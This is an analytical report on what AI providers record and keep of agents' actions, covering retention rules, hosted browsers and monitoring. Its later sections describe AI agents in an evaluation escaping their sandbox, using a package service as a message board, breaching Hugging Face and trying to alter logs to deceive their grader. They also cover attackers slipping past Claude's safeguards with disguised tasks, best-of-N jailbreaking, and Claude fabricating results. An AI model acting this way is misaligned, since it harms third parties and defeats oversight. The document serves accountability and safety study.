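When the shop runs the browser, its software controls every image the provider receives. It can crop the window, cover the card number or, because of a bug, send the same picture twice. A screenshot is therefore no more independent as evidence than the text "refund issued". Even an unaltered screenshot may show a fake purchase. In OpenAI's booking demo, for example, an agent fills in a fictional reservation in a real browser.

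The shop's software can send more than pictures. Google's sample code includes the current web address with each image. With Anthropic's browser tool, the results can contain page text, a list of buttons and fields, and the title and address of each tab. The customer can also turn on a list of the page's network requests, which is off by default and gives the address, status and timing of each request. The list has no field for the contents of a request. It could show that the airline responded to the payment request, but not what the response contained.

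Neither of Anthropic's two tools is currently available in Claude Managed Agents, so a developer who uses them must supply the browser or desktop. The developer may rent it from another firm, as with sandboxes. OpenAI lists several such partners, including Browserbase and E2B, and notes that the firm supplying the environment has its own data policy.

When the run ends, the page shows "Thank you, Dana" and the reference K7QX2M, and the model's final message is that it has booked the trip. OpenAI advises developers to check the outcome as well as the model's answer. Its sample programs read the page again after the model has finished and compare it with what it should show. This check runs in the customer's program after the last request, so OpenAI doesn't receive the result. The customer can therefore easily have better evidence of the outcome than OpenAI does, without hiding anything.

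### The same booking in a hosted browser

The shop could instead give the task to ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to this newer product and, for supported work on websites, to a cloud browser. Developers can use the Agents API to access a browser that OpenAI hosts.

OpenAI now loads the airline's pages on machines it controls. The shop can't alter a screenshot in transit, and the hosted browser, not the shop, connects to the airline's server. Encryption is less of an obstacle than it was for the uploaded sales report, because the browser has to decrypt the airline's replies to display them. In principle, OpenAI could read the words "ticketing pending" in a reply even if the page displays only "Thank you, Dana".

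OpenAI doesn't necessarily keep the page structure, network requests or cookies from its hosted browser. It describes the events and items of an Agents API session as the inputs sent to the agent and the output the agent produces. Neither that description nor OpenAI's general computer use guide lists any of the three among the data OpenAI collects from the browser. OpenAI covers the hosted browser in a separate guide, so an investigator should get the version that applied on the day of the booking. The investigator should also ask OpenAI about each of the three by name, because an answer about screenshots wouldn't show whether OpenAI keeps them.

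OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT Work distinguish cloud conversations from local ones. Cloud conversations sync across the user's devices, so OpenAI has to store them. Local conversations stay on the user's computer, although the model presumably still has to receive the screenshots.

### Other people in the picture

A developer chooses which fields a function returns, but a screenshot copies whatever is in view. A booking function might return a reference and a price. A screenshot taken at the same moment could also show Dana's email address, her frequent-flyer number, and the names and birth dates of two colleagues travelling with her. If the harness captures the whole desktop, the screenshot might also include a chat message that has just popped up.

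Anthropic tells developers to inform end users of the risks and get their consent. Dana may well have agreed, but her colleagues probably don't know that a screenshot showing their birth dates went to an AI company. The developer could hardly have asked everyone whose information might appear on the screen.

Anthropic's classifiers also scan these screenshots for prompt injections, which are instructions that someone has planted in a page to mislead the model. The scan is on by default, and customers can ask Anthropic to turn it off. Google offers a similar scan that customers have to turn on. Because these scans have a narrow purpose, they are poor evidence that the provider noticed a purchase.

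Google's API can produce something closer to that. A proposed action may come with a `safety_decision` that allows it, blocks it or requires the user's confirmation. If the click on "Pay $640" requires confirmation, Google's system classified it as risky before the proposed action left the company's servers. As with MCP approvals, the shop's software could confirm the click without asking Dana.

### What the pictures leave out

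A screenshot contains only what the browser displayed, at the size the harness set. Small print may be illegible, which is why Anthropic's tool has a zoom operation. Anything further down the page, such as a pre-ticked box for $45 of insurance, is missing. The page-reading operation in Anthropic's browser tool also leaves out elements beyond the visible area unless the model's call specifies all elements.

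Much of what a computer does never appears on the screen. A program in the background could be copying files while the agent compares fares. The airline's page could send Dana's details to an advertising firm, or submit a hidden field with a different date from the one shown.

The page can also change between screenshots. A notice that the fare has risen to $710 could appear and disappear within those 36 seconds. A banner that loads late can push the buttons down, so that a click aimed at one lands on another. One of OpenAI's sample programs rechecks the page element's position immediately before clicking, because the page may have changed since the approval. If a harness lacks this check, the browser could perform a different action from the one a manager approved.

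A screenshot cannot establish whether Dana has a ticket. A booking reference identifies a reservation, and the ticket is a separate record that an airline might not issue until it has processed the payment. If the payment fails an hour later, the airline may cancel the reservation and tell Dana by email, while the last screenshot in the provider's record still shows a purchase confirmation.

### When the user takes over

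Some products let the user take control of the browser for passwords and payments. In its 2025 launch post for Operator, OpenAI promised that the product would not collect or screenshot what the user typed during such a takeover. Operator no longer exists, but a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)* mentions logging in by hand in the current cloud browser, so some form of takeover still seems to be available. OpenAI's earlier promise may not cover it.

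Where a promise like this applies, it limits what the provider keeps, but the data still passes through the provider's systems. In a hosted browser, Dana's keystrokes reach the provider's machines before they reach the airline. The first screenshot after she hands back control may also show part of what she typed, such as the last four digits of her card.

In the client-run case, the developer decides when to hand control to the user and whether the harness keeps taking screenshots while the user has it. OpenAI's guidance requires a hand-off for only a few actions, including the last step of a password change and getting past a browser's security warning. The developer should get the user's confirmation immediately before a payment, but permission in the original task can be enough for a login.

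So a developer could follow this guidance and, with Dana's consent, still have the agent type her card number. The number would then be in the proposed call on OpenAI's servers, even if the harness covered it up in the screenshots. Anthropic advises developers to avoid giving the model login details. If the model has to log in, Anthropic tells developers to put the username and password in the prompt, so Anthropic receives both as readable text.

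A takeover also removes evidence about the most important step. The record might jump from the payment page to the confirmation page, with no click on "Pay $640" in between. Dana may have paid for the flight the agent chose, or she may have switched to a more expensive one first. A provider that records nothing during a takeover can't tell who accepted the fare conditions without asking Dana or checking the airline's records.

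### Extensions and the user's own desktop

Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* reports that OpenAI offers a ChatGPT extension for Chrome, a small program that adds functions to the browser. As with Claude Code, the provider supplies the software and the user's computer runs it. Unlike an isolated browser, the extension works in the browser where Dana is already logged in.

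This makes takeovers less useful as a safeguard. If the airline's site has saved Dana's login and card, an agent may be able to buy the ticket without anyone typing a password or card number. The airline receives the booking from her usual computer with her usual cookies, so its records may not show that an agent was involved. The browser probably has other tabs open, perhaps with her bank account or work email.

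Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a similar arrangement in which the agent works on the user's actual desktop, in apps the user has approved. The agent restores hidden apps when it stops, so it evidently hides some while it works. The user sees a notification that pressing Esc aborts the current action immediately. Dana could press Esc to stop an action that Anthropic's servers had already sent and could no longer recall.

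Chrome requires extensions to declare the permissions they need, for example to read pages, list tabs or observe network requests. These permissions limit what the provider's software could collect, and an investigator can look them up. To find out what an extension actually sends, someone has to inspect its traffic while it runs. Dana, or an expert she hires, can do this on her own computer, but only the provider can do it for a hosted browser.

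## How long records are kept and who may read them

Everything the shop's agent sends to the model passes through the provider's servers. Programs may then scan it, the provider may store it, and a person may read it, but each of these can happen without the next. For example, OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material when customers submit them, even if it doesn't store their conversations.

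How long a conversation is kept and who may read it depend on the customer's contract, the features and model used, and whether a scan flagged it. The rules change often. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of models with special storage rules, started with two models in June 2026 and had six by November. A past action falls under the rules in force on the day it happened.

### What each provider stores by default

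OpenAI keeps two kinds of record, abuse monitoring logs and application state. The logs can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Application state is the data a feature needs to work. The Responses API stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off. The Agents API keeps each session until the customer deletes it, so if the shop moved its support agent there, a record that used to last a month could last for years.

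Anthropic's two descriptions of its default data retention don't quite agree. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. The newer *API and data retention* says that conversation content "is not retained by default" except for Covered Models. But it also describes a setting called "Standard data retention (30-day retention)", so 30 days is probably the practical limit for a customer without a special arrangement.

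Some Anthropic products keep data for much longer. Claude Managed Agents keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. Companies can also use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions that ran on their staff's computers, and these transcripts are stored for six years by default.

Google's terms depend on which of its services the customer uses. For the Gemini Developer API, the direct route for developers, Google's *Abuse monitoring* listed a 55-day retention period for prompts, accompanying context and outputs as of February 2026. On Google Cloud, Google may log prompts to most Gemini models only if its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and it keeps those prompts for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. The same refund conversation with the same Gemini model could therefore leave a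 complete record for 55 days on the Developer API but no abuse log on Google Cloud.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

All three companies require customers to get approval for zero data retention, and it covers less than its name suggests.

One reason is that many features can't work without storage. Even when a customer has zero retention at OpenAI, features that the arrangement doesn't cover may store application state. OpenAI also offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but lets features store what they need. A customer with this option could truthfully say that OpenAI doesn't log their conversations for abuse monitoring, even while OpenAI holds a month of their stored responses.

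Anthropic doesn't block ineligible features for these customers either. If a customer uses one, Anthropic treats that as a choice to leave the arrangement for that data. The tools for shell commands, desktops and browsers are eligible because the customer runs them. The MCP connector, code execution and programmatic tool calling are ineligible because Anthropic's servers do part of the work and store data in the process. Basic web search is an exception, since Anthropic runs it but doesn't have to store the results. Zero retention is therefore most widely available for agents whose actions Anthropic knows about only from the customer's reports. In those cases, Anthropic may have neither first-hand evidence of what happened nor a stored copy of what the customer reported.

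Google removes the content and identifying details, such as IP addresses and account IDs, before it writes the log. But Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* says that a customer who connects the model to Google Search can't prevent Google from storing the prompts and output for 30 days. Google's Interactions API also stores the state of a conversation unless the customer switches this off in each request.

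The other reason providers keep records is suspected misuse. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention. If its automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scan identifies as possible child sexual abuse material. After written notice, it can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

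### Special rules for the most capable models

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero retention for everything else. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. A classifier that checks each request separately may flag none of them.

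OpenAI proposed a different answer to the same problem. In August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which keeps content in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and its staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content with OpenAI. In another version, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form and allows human review only if the law requires it.

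Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's system with Anthropic's policy. About a month later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design, with logs kept in the customer's cloud account and alerts sent to the customer's own staff. Until it is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic had introduced its retention rule for safety reasons only about three months before it offered these exceptions. Customers evidently have considerable influence over how much a provider stores, at least when a competitor offers more privacy.

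These designs store the transcript separately from the provider's assessment of it. If a bank's agent did something harmful last week, the transcript may be in the bank's cloud account, while OpenAI has only a category and a severity. OpenAI's systems may still have examined a transcript even if the company tells an investigator that it has none.

### Who may read a stored conversation

Human review usually begins with an automated flag. For customers who had to give up zero retention to use a Covered Model, Anthropic says its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in controlled circumstances, such as after a flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. This log may be more useful than the stored text for finding out whether anyone at Anthropic saw a conversation.

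Authorised Google employees may assess flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. Google Cloud customers with a master agreement are exempt from this by default. For one restricted model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google may log prompts and responses inside the customer's own environment for up to 30 days. Customers with a master agreement are still exempt from human review by default, but not from this logging.

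Buying the model through a cloud company can change who holds the logs. Anthropic is responsible for processing the data when customers use its own API, Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company is responsible instead. Even then, who has access may be unclear. Anthropic says logs of Covered Models on Google's platform stay in Google's cloud, while Google says customers must enable sharing of this data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. These statements could both be true if Anthropic's systems read the logs where Google stores them. A request for records should therefore go to both companies.

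### An action on day 1 and a complaint on day 45

Suppose a man contacts the shop's support agent on day 1 and pretends to be Lena, a customer who has recently moved. He asks to check the address for a parcel, and the agent looks it up and tells him. When he turns up at her door weeks later, Lena first suspects a mutual friend. On day 45, she works out that the address came from the shop and complains.

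| Where the conversation might be | What exists on day 2 | What exists on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider that stores content for up to 30 days | The transcript | Probably nothing, unless a scan flagged it |
| Gemini Developer API, with 55 days of storage | The transcript | The transcript, for about 11 more days |
| Provider with zero data retention | No transcript, though Anthropic would have its classifier results | The same, if Anthropic still has those results |
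| Agent session that the provider stores until deletion | The session | The session, unless the shop has deleted it |
| The shop's own log, kept for six months | Whatever the shop chose to log | The same, for about four and a half more months |

If the provider stores transcripts for 30 days, Lena is about two weeks too late. Usage and billing data might still show that the shop's account was active on day 1, but not what anyone wrote. The shop could have asked the provider before day 31 to preserve the transcript, but it had no reason to until Lena complained. Lena could hardly have asked the provider herself, because she had no way of knowing which company's model the shop used.

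The longer retention periods for flagged content probably won't help her either, because a customer asking a shop about a delivery address looks ordinary and a classifier would have had little reason to flag the conversation. These exceptions preserve evidence of harm that the provider's systems recognised at the time, but victims' complaints are most needed for harm that those systems missed.

A later request can extend how long the evidence is kept. Many harnesses resend the whole conversation with each request, so if the man had returned to the same chat on day 20, the new request would have included the messages from day 1. A provider with 30-day storage could keep that copy until day 50.

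In most of these cases, Lena depends on the shop's log. A log of the whole conversation could show how the man persuaded the agent, while one with only tool calls might show that the agent looked up her address but not why. The shop also has a conflict of interest over what the log contains, because it may owe her compensation.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also sets six months as the minimum period for keeping the logs of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The shop's support agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a bank's agent that helps decide on loans to individuals probably would.

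Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's "provider" and "deployer" to keep the logs they control. The Act defines the provider of a high-risk system as the firm that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. That may be the bank or its software supplier rather than the company that runs the language model. A bank could therefore have to keep six months of logs for an agent even if the model company stores nothing. The general rule doesn't require the logs to include every tool call or result.

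None of these duties apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

The Act also requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that companies in fields such as banking and healthcare lack the monitoring systems that regulators assume they have. A firm could comply with a rule to keep logs for six months without anyone reading them.

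### Studying many conversations without reading them

A provider can also study how people use its models without having its staff read individual conversations. *Commercial Customers*, an index of Anthropic help articles, describes the company's Clio system as a way to analyse usage patterns while protecting user data. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or users before analysts see the results.

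This method can reveal uses that nobody thought to search for. If thousands of customers start building agents that negotiate rents, a group with that title would appear even if no one at Anthropic had a category for it. But the method is much worse at finding a conversation like the one about Lena's address.

Suppose a provider analyses a million customer-service conversations, and in 40 of them an impostor is trying to get someone's address (the figures here are invented). If these are summarised as "customer asks to confirm a delivery address", they will be grouped with perhaps 60,000 genuine requests, and analysts won't be able to tell them apart. A better summary might include the fact that the customer didn't seem to know their own address, and the 40 could then form their own group. But if the system drops groups smaller than 50, analysts still wouldn't see it. Lowering the minimum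 to 20 would reveal the impostors, but also many small groups of innocent people whose privacy the minimum protects.

Aggregation also hides the order of events. A group called "address confirmation" doesn't show whether an agent checked the customer's identity before or after it gave out the address. Aggregation also doesn't separate refunds on test systems from real ones.

### Should providers see more?

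*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that society needs information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Its reasons include holding people accountable for harm and noticing problems that appear only when many agents interact. The paper assesses ways of getting this information, including activity logs, but does not recommend adopting them immediately, partly because of the risks to privacy.

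Companies that run models have a more specific reason to want this information: it can reveal misuse spread across many customers. The man who got Lena's address might try the same story three times at each of 30 shops. No shop could discover the pattern from its own three slightly odd conversations, but a provider that served them all would have 90, many with nearly the same wording, and could warn the shops or block the attempts.

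Anthropic reports that some attempts at misuse involve credentials stolen from its business customers. If a thief uses the shop's API key in his own program, the requests don't pass through the shop's servers, so the shop's log of its agent doesn't record them. The shop might notice a higher bill, but only the provider would have the thief's requests.

More stored data would help with both of these problems because the evidence is in the requests. It would help much less in establishing what agents have done, since storing the words "refund issued" for longer does not make them better evidence that a refund was issued.

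The stricter rules would not have helped Lena either. Anthropic's 30-day requirement for its most capable models is meant to catch ongoing misuse, and by day 45 the transcript would normally be gone. To help with complaints like hers, a provider would have to keep ordinary conversations for months, which would be much more intrusive than the current policies.

Customers object mainly on grounds of confidentiality. Many of the companies that Anthropic consulted work under rules about who may see legally privileged documents, unpublished business information or reports on drug safety. If they give another company custody of such data, they may also have to notify all their clients and change contracts. The people the data describes often have no contract with the provider, as with Lena, who bought something from a shop and never agreed to have a model company store her address.

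If providers stored more, a few companies would also accumulate the private business of a great many others. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring how companies train their models, and finds the law on such monitoring underdeveloped compared with the technology. Promises to restrict access can't fully protect data from later demands, as not storing it would. Even where OpenAI excludes stored content from human review, it makes an exception for review that the law requires.

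Keeping the logs with the customer partly answers this objection. The provider's software still has to process the text, but its staff can't browse it. But a limited alert may not give the provider enough information to make a fair decision. If OpenAI learns only that an account shows severe signs of hacking, it may not be able to tell whether the account belongs to a criminal or to a security firm testing a client's systems with permission. OpenAI lets customers appeal and submit evidence, so an honest firm can probably clear its name, though its work may be interrupted first.

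It is also unclear how well these systems would catch the man with 30 shops. Both companies say they want to detect misuse that spreads across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether its software would compare conversations that 30 unrelated customers keep in separate storage. If the software doesn't, the design would lose some of the benefit that made the case for storage so strong.

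Customers also argue that they are better placed to interpret an alert. The shop knows that 500 refunds at three in the morning were a test of its new payment system. The provider may not be able to tell this from the transcripts, even if it reads all 500. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly argue that if a bank's agent turns down a new client, a reviewer needs to know the field to tell whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

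This argument works only if the customer is honest and has noticed the problem. Under Anthropic's new design, alerts go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. That makes sense for a large bank with a security department that can investigate a rogue employee. But if a two-person firm built its agent to commit fraud, the alerts would go to the people committing it. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on models in use, and found that the technology for 15 of them already exists in commercial products. But those 15 are ready only if the company operating the AI system cooperates and its users have limited capabilities. Customer-held logs therefore seem reasonable for vetted firms, but considerably riskier as a default for everyone.

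Cost limits what either side could do. Srikumar and Nguyen think logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for a bank, and note that the data is spread across companies that don't share it. But scanning is getting cheaper. Anthropic cut the extra computing cost of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a quick check on all traffic and a thorough one only on suspicious traffic. Human review is harder to scale, and security analysts already miss important alerts among the thousands they receive each day.

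Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more closely than low-stakes ones, such as those that summarise meetings. I expect this to help most inside a bank or hospital, where the same organisation knows the stakes and has the right to read the records. A model provider taking this approach would have to monitor most closely the customers with the strongest reasons to deny it access to their records.

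## What providers have learned and missed from their own records

A provider may fail to notice what an agent did because the record is missing, because it lacks context, or because nobody examined it in time. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong person, the provider may have deleted the conversation before anyone complained. It may still have the refund call but be unable to tell whether the call reached a live payment system. Or the transcript may contain a protest from the shopper who was owed the refund, but nobody reads it for a month.

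Storing records for longer helps only when records are missing. If the records lack context, the provider needs information from someone else, such as the shop or Stripe. If nobody examines the records, the provider needs monitoring and staff who can act on an alert. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, both companies had detailed records of their agents' actions but recognised the harm only after it had happened.

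### Nearly a million tool calls, rated by a model

The study Anthropic published in February 2026 shows how much a provider can learn about customers' agents from its own traffic. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Its model Claude assessed each call in context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and rated the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 means nothing bad follows if the action goes wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means the agent appears to follow explicit instructions, and high autonomy means it operates independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

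Calls that retrieved patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, slightly above the 1.7 for agents that sent meeting reminders. The averages don't show why Claude rated the trades so low for risk, though perhaps many of them looked small or simulated. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level and treats the scores as a way to compare actions.

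Claude also estimated how closely people supervise these agents. Eighty percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These numbers are reassuring, but Anthropic could check them only in limited ways. Its privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying conversations, so they validated Claude's classifications on internal data where they could. When Claude classified a conversation as having no human involved, it was nearly always right. It was wrong more often when it classified a human as involved, because a conversation can contain text by a person who isn't steering the agent. For example, if an agent moderates comments on a website, every transcript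 contains a human's words, even if nobody supervises the agent.

Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. In a footnote, it describes the 80% as an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight. This bound is loose because it counts safeguards such as restricted permissions, which need no human, so the 73% is more informative.

The 73% is an upper bound only on the human involvement that is visible in a conversation. Suppose that Claude wrongly found a human in 10 of every 100 calls, and that another 15 had a reviewer Anthropic couldn't see (both figures are invented). The true share would then be 73 − 10 + 15, or 78%. If the mistakes outnumbered the hidden reviewers, it would be below 73%.

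Differences between groups of calls may be more reliable than the percentages for each group, provided Claude makes similar mistakes in each. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The 0.8% is easy to misread as the share of agents that do something irreversible. In this sample it amounts to about 8,000 calls. But Anthropic sampled calls, so an agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that makes a single payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. If every run consisted of 50 calls and irreversible actions were spread over them at random, the share of runs with at least one such action would be

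$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{50} \approx 0.33$$

or about a third. Irreversible actions surely aren't spread at random, since an agent that emails one customer will probably email others, so the real share could be much lower. Anthropic can't calculate it for API customers because it has no reliable way to join their requests into sessions.

### What complete sessions add

For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and study how supervision changes over time. The median turn, from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

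Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without individual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each action.

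This makes the API figures harder to interpret. A call that nobody approved may come from an agent running unattended or from one whose owner is watching and ready to stop it within seconds, and a single call often looks the same in both cases. A complete session can show that a user interrupted the agent, which is good evidence that they were paying attention, but if they never interrupted, it can't show whether they were watching.

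Anthropic's best information about how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, whose users overwhelmingly write software. People can test software before they release it, so mistakes are comparatively easy to catch. People who supervise trading or refund agents may not share these users' habits.

### Trades and thefts that may have been tests

As with the shop's refunds, a test system can return the same words as a live one, so Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its sample took place. A broker's records would show whether they did, but a broker has no reason to send them to the company that runs the model.

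Apparent data thefts are even harder to interpret, because a good test resembles a real theft. The group with the highest published risk score, 6.0, consisted of calls that gave software hidden ways to steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features. A criminal might ask for this, but so might a researcher testing whether the model would agree. The researcher has good reason to remove every sign of a test, because the model might otherwise behave better than usual. Anthropic's classifications don't separate such tests from real use.

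The provider could ask the customer about a single serious case, but it can hardly do so for a million calls. Asking also would not distinguish a researcher from a thief, since both would claim to be researchers.

Missing context can make a provider too strict as well as too lenient. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was investigating an attack on its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff submitted the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The safeguards examined the text immediately but couldn't distinguish a company studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an openly available model on its own machines.

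### An espionage campaign seen from the accounts

A provider can learn more from a sustained campaign than from a single call. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated it for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. It attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but doesn't give its evidence.

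The attackers' own software kept track of the campaign and gave Claude small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate without the wider context. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. These tactics worked long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

The pattern of requests was more informative than any single request. At the peak, the accounts made thousands of requests, at rates of several operations per second, which no person could have matched by hand. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which Anthropic took as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information and not writing explanations for people to read. A provider can measure the speed and size of requests on its own servers, so this evidence doesn't depend on accurate reports from the attackers' tools.

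Anthropic also used these patterns to estimate that the model did 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. This estimate may be too high, because Anthropic could observe only the work that involved Claude. Suppose Anthropic saw Claude do the equivalent of 85 hours of work and people do 15. If the group's staff spent another 50 hours on work that didn't involve Claude, the model's share would be 57% instead of 85%.

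Anthropic validated only "a handful of successful intrusions" among the roughly 30 targets, and it doesn't explain how. It notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some of the confirmation may have come from them. An organisation's own login records could show that someone had used a stolen password, while Anthropic could see from the attackers' accounts only that their software had reported a login.

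The model's statements were even weaker evidence. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained passwords or keys that didn't work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed. If Anthropic had counted each success the model reported, it would have overestimated the damage.

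Claude also wrote the campaign's documentation, including lists of the systems it had found and the credentials it had collected. These files are the model's own account of its work, though an investigator could easily mistake them for a log. Where they conflict with a tool's reported result, as when a tool returns "login failed" and Claude writes "access obtained", the tool's result is usually the better evidence.

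Once Anthropic banned the group's accounts, it could no longer see the campaign. The company found signs that the attackers had handed over access to other teams, who could have continued without Claude.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack that Hugging Face was investigating in July 2026 came from agents OpenAI was testing. OpenAI ran the models, the harness and the sandboxes, so it had none of the difficulties that arise when a customer runs the tools. It still didn't recognise what had happened until a week after the attack ended.

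The agents were taking an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents tried to find the solutions online instead of solving the tasks. They used a flaw in an internal service for software packages to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An internal research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

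OpenAI's staff had noticed related activity several times before they made the connection.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the package service as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no intervention at this point |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary |
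| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's public disclosure | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

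Responders did examine the alert of 27 June and correctly identified its source, but they underestimated what it meant. It may have looked harmless because network scanning is ordinary in a hacking test. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, or didn't grasp its significance, when they dealt with the outage in early July. Different people had seen parts of the evidence, but nobody had put them together.

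Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company says more mildly that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

By 17 July, each company had evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and had records of more than 17,000 events, but it didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity, yet it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues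 (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the attack traffic alone gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI.

The records were very informative once people knew what to look for. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face combined logs from a sandbox the agent had used with logs from its own platform. The agents may have taken other actions that Hugging Face did not recover.

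OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from millions of training and evaluation runs and found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that impossible tasks led the agents to look for workarounds. The agents had also tried to alter their outputs or message logs to deceive the automated grader. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, though a successful attempt would have been harder to observe.

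Before the incident, OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding, and paid less attention to research runs. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim when it already knew what the attack looked like, and it gives no figure for how many false alarms the system raises. An alert might not have been enough anyway, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

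A new rule addresses that mistake more directly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, responders needed a reason to stop a run.

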